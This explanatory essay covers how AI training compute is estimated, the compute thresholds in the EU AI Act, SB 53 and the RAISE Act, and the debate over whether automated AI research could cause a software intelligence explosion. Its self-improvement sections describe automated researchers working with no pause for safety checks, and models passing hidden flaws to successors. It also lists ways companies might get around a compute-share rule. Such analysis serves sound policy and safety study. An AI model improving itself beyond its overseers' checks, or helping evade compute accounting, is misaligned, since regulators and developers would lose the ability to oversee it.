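If a developer publishes a model's design, an outsider can count the operations. As in running a finished model, each token (a word or word fragment) costs about two operations for every parameter, as the model's stored numbers are called. Training then makes a second pass to work out how to change each parameter, and this costs twice as much as the first. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

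training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The formula is an approximation. In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a layer-by-layer count for the original Transformer, the 2017 ancestor of today's language models, comes to 7.0e18 FLOP. The formula gives a higher figure, 9.6e18 FLOP, mainly because about 62 million of that model's 213 million parameters are in lookup tables and need no arithmetic. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count.

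The second, hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed per chip and the utilisation, which Epoch AI puts at 30% to 50% for large training runs.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first method gives

6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP.

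Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time and a utilisation of 38% to 43% of the 16-bit peak. With 40%, the second method gives

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989e12 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 4.4e25 FLOP.

The second result is 16% higher, perhaps because the chip-hours include restarts and later stages of training that the token count leaves out. Someone who knew the chip-hours but had to guess the utilisation would get anything from 3.3e25 to 5.5e25. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it can. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research service, recommends that developers report both figures, since a large gap between them could expose a false declaration.

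Outsiders know neither the design nor the chip-hours of most closed models, so the third method infers training compute from test results. Epoch AI takes models whose training compute it knows, fits a curve of score against compute for each of many benchmarks, and uses the curves to estimate how much compute would explain a closed model's scores. It estimated the training compute of 11 models this way, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a comparison of Chinese and other models. The method works only if the closed model turns compute into capability about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curves. If its developer has found better algorithms, the estimate will be too high, so the method is least reliable for a company whose AI systems are improving its algorithms.

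### What the published estimates show

Epoch AI grades its confidence in the estimates in its database. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value nine times out of ten, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The estimate of 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the chips and the training time. Taken literally, that grade means a 90% chance that the true value is between 6.5e23 and 6.2e26 FLOP. The compute estimate may be more certain than this, because Epoch grades each model by the least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size.

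xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 1e26 FLOP. The estimate is about 4.6e26, or 23 times GPT-4's, after a little under two years. That works out at about fivefold growth a year, the same as Epoch AI's long-run rate (90% interval: four- to sixfold). Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5e26, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run. Had the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, one of nearly 4e27 would have been due by the autumn of 2026. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it took place.

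More training compute has not always meant a better model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, where a model learns to predict text, as for post-training, which shapes how it answers and solves problems. New techniques in late 2024 made post-training so effective that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model, GPT-5. Applying the same techniques to a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken more experiments and more time than OpenAI could spare.

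Epoch AI also judged that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much as GPT-4. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find Grok 4 much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

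The closed models of 2026 have no comparable published estimates. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without a figure that would show whether it did. The size of a company's fleet gives only an upper limit on its training runs. The half of OpenAI's computing power used for research at the end of 2025, about 870,000 H100e, could have performed about 2.7e27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. A run on a tenth of those chips over the same period would have used 2.7e26 FLOP, less than Grok 3.

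Reinforcement learning makes the totals even harder to estimate, because the model must produce its own attempts at each task before it can be trained on them. Producing an attempt takes two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes about six more. An outsider would need to know how many tokens the model produced and how many it was trained on, and developers seldom publish either number.

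Chip-hours are also a poorer guide for reinforcement learning, because generating attempts leaves more of the hardware idle. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training on the chips they studied. For reinforcement learning, they assumed 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The same spending on chips could therefore buy very different amounts of computation. The error can matter, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of its R1 model's training compute for post-training.

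A large model can generate training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one.

### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose a systemic risk, if it was trained with more than 1e25 FLOP in total. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in this category based on its own assessment.

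A developer must notify the regulator within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows this one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, because committing that many chips requires planning. A regulator could therefore hear of a model before there is anything to test.

It is less clear which computation belongs in the sum. Recital 111 of the Act covers computation used in activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 build on that wording and accept estimates from hardware or from the model's design, provided the developer believes the result is within about 30% of the truth. The two Llama figures would meet that margin. Erben and colleagues propose counting all computation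 that directly contributes to the parameters of the deployed model, with specific exclusions. Computation used to test an idea on a separate small model would then not count, however much the idea improved the final model.

American rules have used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 1e26 operations. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed above 1e20 operations per second, whatever their owners used them for. The order did not specify a number format, so the number of H100s needed to reach that speed depends on which format is assumed. It takes about 101,000 at their dense 16-bit peak, about 51,000 at 8 bits, and about 25,000 at 8 bits with sparsity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

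California's SB 53 kept 1e26 operations as its threshold for a frontier model, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. California counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so its requirements already depend partly on the developer's size.

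| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU line | Multiple of the line in California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2e25 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6e26 | 46 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 50 | 5 |

Epoch AI estimates that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were each trained with less than 6e25 FLOP. If so, they would be above the European threshold but below the American one, although they were among the best models of their time.

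Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 1e26. They think such thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 1e25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Even 1e26 may soon cover too many models for that purpose, since Epoch AI projects about 30 above it by the start of 2027.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold instead. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 1e26 FLOP today will take 1e25 in about two years. A fixed threshold would miss later models with that capability, but a falling one would cover more and more models. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. If that run is Grok 4, the threshold would now be 5e25 FLOP. It would be out of date if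 a developer has since trained a much larger model without disclosing the compute used.

### What a count per model leaves out

The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all start from the total computing used to train a finished model, but most research spending goes to other work. Final training runs took an estimated 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Denain and Wu compared this with about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs' share of the actual FLOP should be higher than their share of spending, because experiments usually achieve lower utilisation. For example, if final runs took 10% of spending at 40% utilisation and everything else ran at 20%, final runs would account for 18% of the FLOP.

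The imaginary fleet of a million H100s described earlier performs 3.1e27 FLOP in 90 days, enough for 3,000 experiments of 1e24 FLOP each. Together the experiments would total 30 times the American threshold, but each would be only a tenth of the European one. The fleet's owner could instead use half of it to run AI agents that write code and design experiments. Running a finished model is not training, so this work would add nothing to any model's training total unless its output became training data.

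Successful self-improvement would also reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. If the agents doubled algorithmic efficiency, the company's next release might be as capable as the last one but fall below a legal compute threshold that the last one exceeded. A software intelligence explosion could in principle happen without any increase in the size of training runs.

SB 53 requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries give officials some information about research agents, but the law doesn't limit how much computing power those agents use.

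### Proposals to regulate the company's whole computing power

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the developer instead of the model. The rules could apply once a company's total yearly spending on AI research or on computing passes a threshold, and the duties could include guarding algorithmic secrets and watching for sabotage of internal systems. Spending on three thousand small experiments would count in full towards that threshold. A company above the threshold could still divide its chips as it liked.

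The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests setting thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated research would be dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff into applications for customers or into making automated research safer.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, describes a rule that would require a company to reserve minimum shares of its computing power for certain uses. For example, at least 70% would have to go to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose results the company publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and research agents. Requiring 100% for customers would amount to a pause.

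This would be a drastic change for the companies of 2026. Paying and free users together accounted for at most 34% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of the year, so their share would have to double. At the end of 2025, OpenAI would have had about 87,000 H100e for capability research, a tenth of what it had for all research. But if its computing power kept quadrupling every year, 5% of it would equal that earlier total for all research after about 20 months.

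The AI Futures Project expects companies to look for ways around the rule. For instance, an outside customer could generate training data and sell it back to the developer, or the developer could train on records of its customers' conversations. The proposal would ban both, and auditors with employee-level access would check how the company used its chips. The publication rule exists because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company that did capability research on the published share would pay for all of it and give its competitors the results. But if researchers had to publish everything, they might avoid testing safety methods on the company's best and most secret models.

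The group doesn't regard fixed shares as ideal, because they would slow progress most while AI systems are still relatively weak, when extra time is worth least. One alternative would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which would act directly on the feedback loop. The group prefers a ceiling on risk that outside assessors would enforce, though this would depend far more on judgement and be easier for a hostile government to abuse.

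Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model of how a company divides its computing power. The company starts with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. It takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms the top human experts, while its fleet doubles every six months. Research speed varies with the square root of computing power, so halving the share for capability research cuts the speed by 29%, which delays the company by 4.1 months in the model. Without fleet growth, the delay would be 7.5 months.

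A rough estimate from the same formula is that, with the 5% share, the company would finish at about month 33 instead of month 18. If published safety work helped capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the company would finish at about month 28. A tenfold cut would therefore delay the company by 10 to 15 months. These estimates depend on the square root, which Gan assumed rather than measured.

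Gan asks who should give up computing power for extra safety research. If it comes from customers, each new capability arrives on its original date. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each capability arrives, but customers wait longer for the best models and for the chips that research will eventually free up. Gan caps the customers' loss at 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months. With that cap and an unchanged research share, the safety share can rise from 5% to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Doing most of the safety work early lowers it to 51%. The 75% starting risk is a scenario from the AI Futures Project. If the risk starts at 25% instead, doing most of the safety work early lowers it to 14%.

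Whether it is cheaper to take computing power from customers or from research depends on the company. In Gan's baseline, taking it from customers is cheaper, provided that they can use the chips research releases at the end. Research becomes the cheaper source once capability research takes more than 64% of the total. At least 73% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 were for something other than paying customers, which suggests that research is its cheaper source, although that figure includes free users and some safety work. OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 suggests that customers are its cheaper source. The answer also depends on how quickly extra computing power becomes less valuable to customers, which Gan had to assume.

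The model assumes that a regulator can observe and enforce the split. Gan also tested a rule that sets the shares before the regulator knows how safety research works. At the 11.5% cap, this rule came within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice the regulator could make with that knowledge, as long as safety work did not also advance capabilities. When it did, and customers could use the released chips, the gap reached 5.9 points, because an informed regulator could have required more safety research for the same loss to customers.

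## The case that one company's computing power is enough

A company that fully automated its AI research might see progress accelerate without buying more chips. Eth and Davidson argue this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They claim that a large fleet of chips could run far more AI researchers than any company has human researchers, and that these AI researchers could improve algorithms faster than new improvements become harder to find. They call a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely" if nobody acts to prevent it, but add that they can't be confident either way.

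### How many AI researchers a fleet could run

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a model can then run many copies. In early 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected this number to reach many millions within a few years, because it grows with the size of the model. If a developer doubles both the parameters and the training data, training takes four times as much computation, but running a copy takes only twice as much. A fleet that can train the larger model in the same time can therefore run twice as many copies of it as the original fleet could run of the smaller model.

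For the imaginary fleet of a million H100s, one way to estimate the workforce is to compare chips with brains. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a figure of 1e15 FLOP/s for the human brain, from a report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. At 40% of its dense 16-bit peak, the fleet would match

4e20 FLOP/s ÷ 1e15 FLOP/s per brain = 400,000 brains.

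Chips also run all 168 hours of the week, so the fleet would do the work of about 1.7 million researchers working 40 hours a week. This assumes that an AI system gets as much research out of each operation as a brain does, which nobody has shown. The estimate of a brain's computing speed is also uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The fleet would match 40 million brains at 1e13 FLOP/s per brain, but only 4,000 at 1e17.

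The other way is to compare the rate at which the fleet could produce tokens with human reading speed. This requires more assumptions, all of them round numbers for illustration.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters, all used for every token | 100 billion |
| Memory for the parameters, at 8 bits each | 100 gigabytes |
| Operations per token | 200 billion |
| Utilisation | 5% of the dense 8-bit peak |
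| Human reading speed | 240 words a minute, or 5.3 tokens a second |
| Memory for each copy's current task | 5 gigabytes |

The fleet would then produce

2e21 FLOP/s × 0.05 ÷ 2e11 FLOP per token ≈ 500 million tokens per second,

as many as 93 million people could read in the same time.

Memory is the reason for assuming 5% utilisation instead of 40%. A server with eight H100s holds 640 gigabytes. The parameters take up 100 gigabytes, which all the copies on the server can share. Each copy also needs 5 gigabytes for its own record of the text it has read and written, so 108 copies fit. To produce one more token for every copy, the server has to read all 640 gigabytes, which takes 24 milliseconds. Each copy can therefore produce at most 42 tokens a second, which uses at most 5.7% of the chips' arithmetic capacity.

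Memory also limits the fleet to 13.5 million copies at a time, each working at about seven times human reading speed. If each copy needed 50 gigabytes to work through much longer documents, only 1.35 million would fit. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token needs less arithmetic, but the unused parameters still take up memory.

The token method gives more than 200 times as many workers as the brain method because it counts a token of text as equal to the thought a person has while reading it. Eth and Davidson warn that the first fully automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. At 3,000 seconds to one, the 93 million workers would do the work of 31,000 experts. If the company also kept nine tenths of its chips for experiments, the remaining workers would do the work of 3,100 experts.

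Even that is three times the research staff of 1,000 in Davidson and Houlden's example. The claim of a very large workforce therefore holds under most of these assumptions, though the advantage is small in the least favourable case. Eth and Davidson expect the advantage to grow quickly as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for each unit of thinking.

### When progress speeds up by itself

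A larger workforce speeds up research once. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to add more research capacity than the next one requires. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, and the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before.

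The general condition follows from a short derivation. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, as before, and let L be the amount of research labour. The growth rate of A is

Ȧ/A = k · L^λ · A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better.

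Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed fleet, L is proportional to A, because algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips do twice as much research. Substituting A for L gives

Ȧ/A = k′ · A^(λ−β).

When A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Each doubling is shorter than the one before if λ > β, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds 1. This is the same condition as ε > 1 in the earlier formula, where ε = 1 + λ − β.

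| λ | β | r | Next doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | about 7% shorter | 7.5 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.7 | about 20% longer | 26 months |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. In the first row, the formula makes A infinite after about 15 months, so a realistic model needs a ceiling. In the last row, progress is steadily slowing, but algorithms still become a thousand times better in a little over two years.

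Eth and Davidson also stress that a fizzle can be fast. Their example leaves out duplicated work, in effect setting λ to 1, so with r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first doubling took one month, AI systems would still become about 30 times better in just under a year. They compare this very roughly to the recent pace of AI progress from better algorithms and more chips together. If r were 3, the three doublings after the first would take 19 days, 12 days and about a week.

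### What Forethought thinks r is

Researchers can estimate r from past growth rates, before any fully automated researcher exists. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the gain from extra researchers offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Then λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, and r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of labour. This means r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

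Eth and Davidson collected the estimates below. All but the last come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition (training compute) | 1.4 (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data) | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles of a standard form | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

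The last figure comes from comparing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and Eth and Davidson give it little weight. They raise the estimates to a best guess of 1 to 4 because several kinds of improvement multiply each other and because better software gives AI systems new abilities as well as lower costs. They then reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 because all the data come from years when researchers had more computing power every year.

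Davidson and Houlden start from the image-recognition figure and adjust it step by step.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training and better use of finished models add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger fleets on which to find easy improvements | 1.7 |
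| Earlier AI systems and people have already found many of the easy improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first figure is a direct estimate of r. The step from 3 to 1.7 also uses data, comparing Epoch's doubling time of 9 months for image recognition with the 16 months OpenAI found for a fixed level of performance. The other steps are largely judgement, and the result is very sensitive to them. For the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden gave more weight to the experiments and settled on 2. If they had used 1.7 and kept the later adjustments the same, r would have ended at the threshold of 1.0.

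They also check the result by counting only savings in the cost of running a model, not new abilities. This gives an r between 1 and 2, which they consider consistent with 1.2. But the check leaves out their three reductions for fixed chips and for easy improvements already made. If those reductions also apply here, the range falls to about 0.3 to 0.6.

In their simulation, Davidson and Houlden let r range from a third of the median to three times the median (0.4 to 3.6), with equal proportional steps equally likely. This puts the chance that r exceeds 1 at a little under 60%. The evidence makes acceleration plausible, but most of it concerns software other than language models, and the median is close enough to 1 that changing one judgement could move it below 1.

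### How fast and how far an explosion might go

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation on the day a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. Their example company has 1e21 FLOP/s for running these systems, equal to the peak 16-bit speed of the million-H100 fleet. From then on, its stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or to understand what the systems have done.

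Each step of the simulation is one doubling of "software", which covers algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. Software doubles when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. After each simulated doubling, they calculate how long the next will take and lower r slightly, so that it reaches zero when software reaches its physical limits. They run the simulation many times with random values from four ranges.

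| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress when automation begins | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on research labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the last row, half of research progress is attributed to labour and half to computing power for experiments, which does not grow, so the exponent is lower than the 0.6 in the earlier examples. Critics mainly dispute the assumption that labour can replace experiments this easily.

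The middle value of 8 for the initial speed-up is cautious compared with three other estimates. When five AI researchers were asked directly, their answers implied that software progress would be 10 times faster. Their estimates of the separate sources of speed-up implied that it would be 28 times faster. Davidson and Houlden's own formula gives 15, but they chose a lower number because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

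Estimating how much more efficient AI training could become involves even more guesswork. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s for 30 years performs about 1e24 operations, and Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 1e28. AI training could then become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They add a factor of between 10,000 and 10 billion because human learning is far from ideal. For instance, people see little data for the size of their brains and spend much of their time on matters unrelated to their work. The lowest total gain they allow is a millionfold. The largest gain they found in Epoch's data was about a hundredfold over three years, for models of GPT-2's quality.

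| Progress at recent rates | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

"Progress" here means the recent pace of improvement from better software and more chips combined. Going from GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, to ChatGPT took three years of such progress. Davidson and Houlden call the simulation a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise readers not to put much faith in the exact numbers.

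The feedback loop has little effect on the one-year figures. If software supplied only half of recent progress, as assumed, three years of progress in one year requires software to improve at six times its recent pace. If the pace jumped when automation began and then stayed constant, the assumed range of initial speed-ups would give a 60% chance of three years' progress in one year and a 17% chance of ten. The full simulation gives nearly the same results. Feedback makes a clear difference over four months, when a constant pace would give only a 21% chance of three years' progress and no chance of ten. The one-year forecast therefore depends mainly on the assumed initial speed-up. If that assumption is right, a very fast year is likely even if r is about 1.

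*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a faster explosion. Its forecast is based mainly on estimates of how long human researchers would take to build superhuman AI without help from AI, and how much AI would shorten that time. Davidson and Houlden report that the median forecast is eight months from an AI that matches the best human programmers to one that is far better than any human AI researcher, then another five months to superintelligence in every kind of mental work. By their rough conversion, that is about ten years of progress in 13 months. They give a 20% chance of an explosion faster than this.

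*AI 2027* also allows for limited computing power. The AI researchers interviewed for it thought that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their own work by only 40%. From this answer and a few other assumptions, *AI 2027* calculates that 900 times as much labour would speed up software progress 21-fold. However, the interviewees were estimating the effect of a tenfold cut, and each automated researcher would have hundreds of times less computing power than human researchers are used to.

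### Whether long training runs would prevent it

Training a frontier model from scratch can take months, so automated researchers might find better algorithms every week and still have to wait for a model that uses them. Eth and Davidson reply that the same improvements can shorten the runs. Suppose a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times more efficient. The company could use a factor of 3 to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to make the new model more capable. It could also skip the new run and improve a finished model through better instructions, better tools or a short round of fine-tuning. They conclude that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

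Davidson and Houlden tested this in a variant of the simulation where training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. Each halving uses up one doubling of software, so in a typical explosion the pace would double after six doublings of software instead of five. The probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points.

That small change follows largely from the formula they used, which makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual but can never turn acceleration into slowdown. The variant therefore can't be used to test the objection that long runs could do so.

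A rough calculation still supports part of the reply. With the middle speed-up of 8, training efficiency would double about every 23 days. Software doubles in 11 days, and cutting a 60-day run to that length would require a roughly fivefold gain in efficiency, which would take about two months. Davidson and Houlden say their initial speed-up already allows for training time. If it doesn't fully do so, a two-month delay is tolerable in a one-year forecast but would take up half of a four-month explosion.

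Some waiting would also remain, however efficient training became. In reinforcement learning, a model may need many rounds of practice, one after another. If each round takes a day because the model must wait for an outside test, a hundred rounds take a hundred days. The company would also have to test each new model before trusting it with the next round of research. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The simulation leaves out such checks. The reply to the objection is therefore fairly convincing for an explosion that lasts a year or more, but much weaker for one that lasts a few months.

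### Anthropic's plan to close the loop

Anthropic expects to hand more and more of its research to its own models. A timeline in its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) begins with people writing code on laptops and ends with "Closing the loop", a stage dated "20XX?" when AI agents could become capable enough to build and train models themselves. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

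*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the prospectus as making closing the loop Anthropic's core business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. In the amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it might be very close to recursive self-improvement, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic alla SEC* (2026). Anthropic also lists the plan among its risks. CBS News reported that a model could pass hidden flaws on to its successors, and *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes a warning that capabilities may advance faster than the company can develop safeguards.

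These statements are evidence of what Anthropic intends, partly because a company can be liable for misleading investors. They are weaker evidence that the plan will work, because Anthropic wants to sell shares, so it has a reason to make its prospects look large, and it must disclose even risks that may never materialise.

Anthropic also does not claim that its present chips would be enough. In a June passage that NE Herald quoted, it wrote that the trend points to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor "given enough compute". Its contracts provide for far more chips than it uses today. A company that expected a software intelligence explosion on its existing chips might still sign such contracts, because it has customers to serve and can't be sure the explosion will come. But Anthropic is planning for the wider loop, with a growing number of chips, whereas Forethought's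 argument is about a fixed number.

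## The case that computing power would hold self-improvement back

Sceptics doubt that a company could speed up AI progress on the chips it already has, because automated researchers would think of new algorithms much faster than the company could test them. They also doubt that it could get more chips fast enough, because it would depend on factories it doesn't own and AI developers already use a large part of the world's supply.

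### Ideas need tests

Researchers can't tell from theory alone whether a new training method will work, so they train one model with it and another without it, then compare the results. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes AI laboratories as short of computing power for these experiments, not short of researchers. If that is right, a company that added a million automated researchers without adding computing power would mostly have more experiments waiting to run.

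The new researchers could make better use of the machines by planning experiments more carefully, stopping hopeless ones early and removing waste from the code. But those savings run out at some point, and meanwhile improvements get harder to find, so each takes more tests than the last. Progress then slows, however many researchers the company runs. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote both Forethought studies behind the opposite case, sets out this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and considers it the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that a shortage of training data could also slow progress.

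### A ceiling on the pace of progress

Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another, the constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = [α·K^ρ + (1−α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, all measured as multiples of today's level. The weight α is how much each input matters at the start. Davidson sets it at 0.5 because companies pay a great deal for both talented researchers and extra chips, as he explained in a forum discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1−ρ), so a negative ρ means an elasticity below 1.

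Suppose ρ is −0.2 and the fleet stays the same, so K remains 1. As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and drops out of the formula. What remains is

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32.

Even unlimited research labour would therefore make progress only 32 times as fast as today. The last column of the table applies the formula to Davidson and Houlden's example, in which automation multiplies research labour by 900.

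| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Pace with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 3.7 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | about 6 | 4.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 10 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 13 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 17 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 30 |

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to ρ: moving ρ halfway to zero squares it.

Epoch AI based the sceptical case on a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. In a passage that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI concluded that a software explosion under those conditions would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold, but said it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. Davidson reports that estimates of ρ from the wider economy run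 from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100.

Progress may not accelerate even if the ceiling is high, because improvements get harder to find, which the formula leaves out. Progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1, and r is proportional to how much extra labour raises the pace. With equal weights, 1% more labour raises the pace by 0.5% at the start. If ρ is −0.2, then after a 900-fold increase in labour, another 1% raises it by only 0.2%. Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2, which assumes that ρ is zero, would fall to about 0.5. Progress would jump on the day of full automation, and then each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the one before. To keep r above 1 after the 900-fold increase, ρ would have to be above about −0.05, unless experiments also needed less computing power.

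Limited computing power can prevent acceleration even where there is no ceiling. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, if ρ is zero but computing power has a weight of two thirds, the effective returns to research labour fall about threefold, to below 1.

### Whether figures from factories apply to AI research

Davidson thinks estimates from other industries are a poor guide to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by a thousand or more. Most of the estimates also cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is why ρ looks close to zero in long-run growth. Reorganising a factory can take years, but Davidson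 suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

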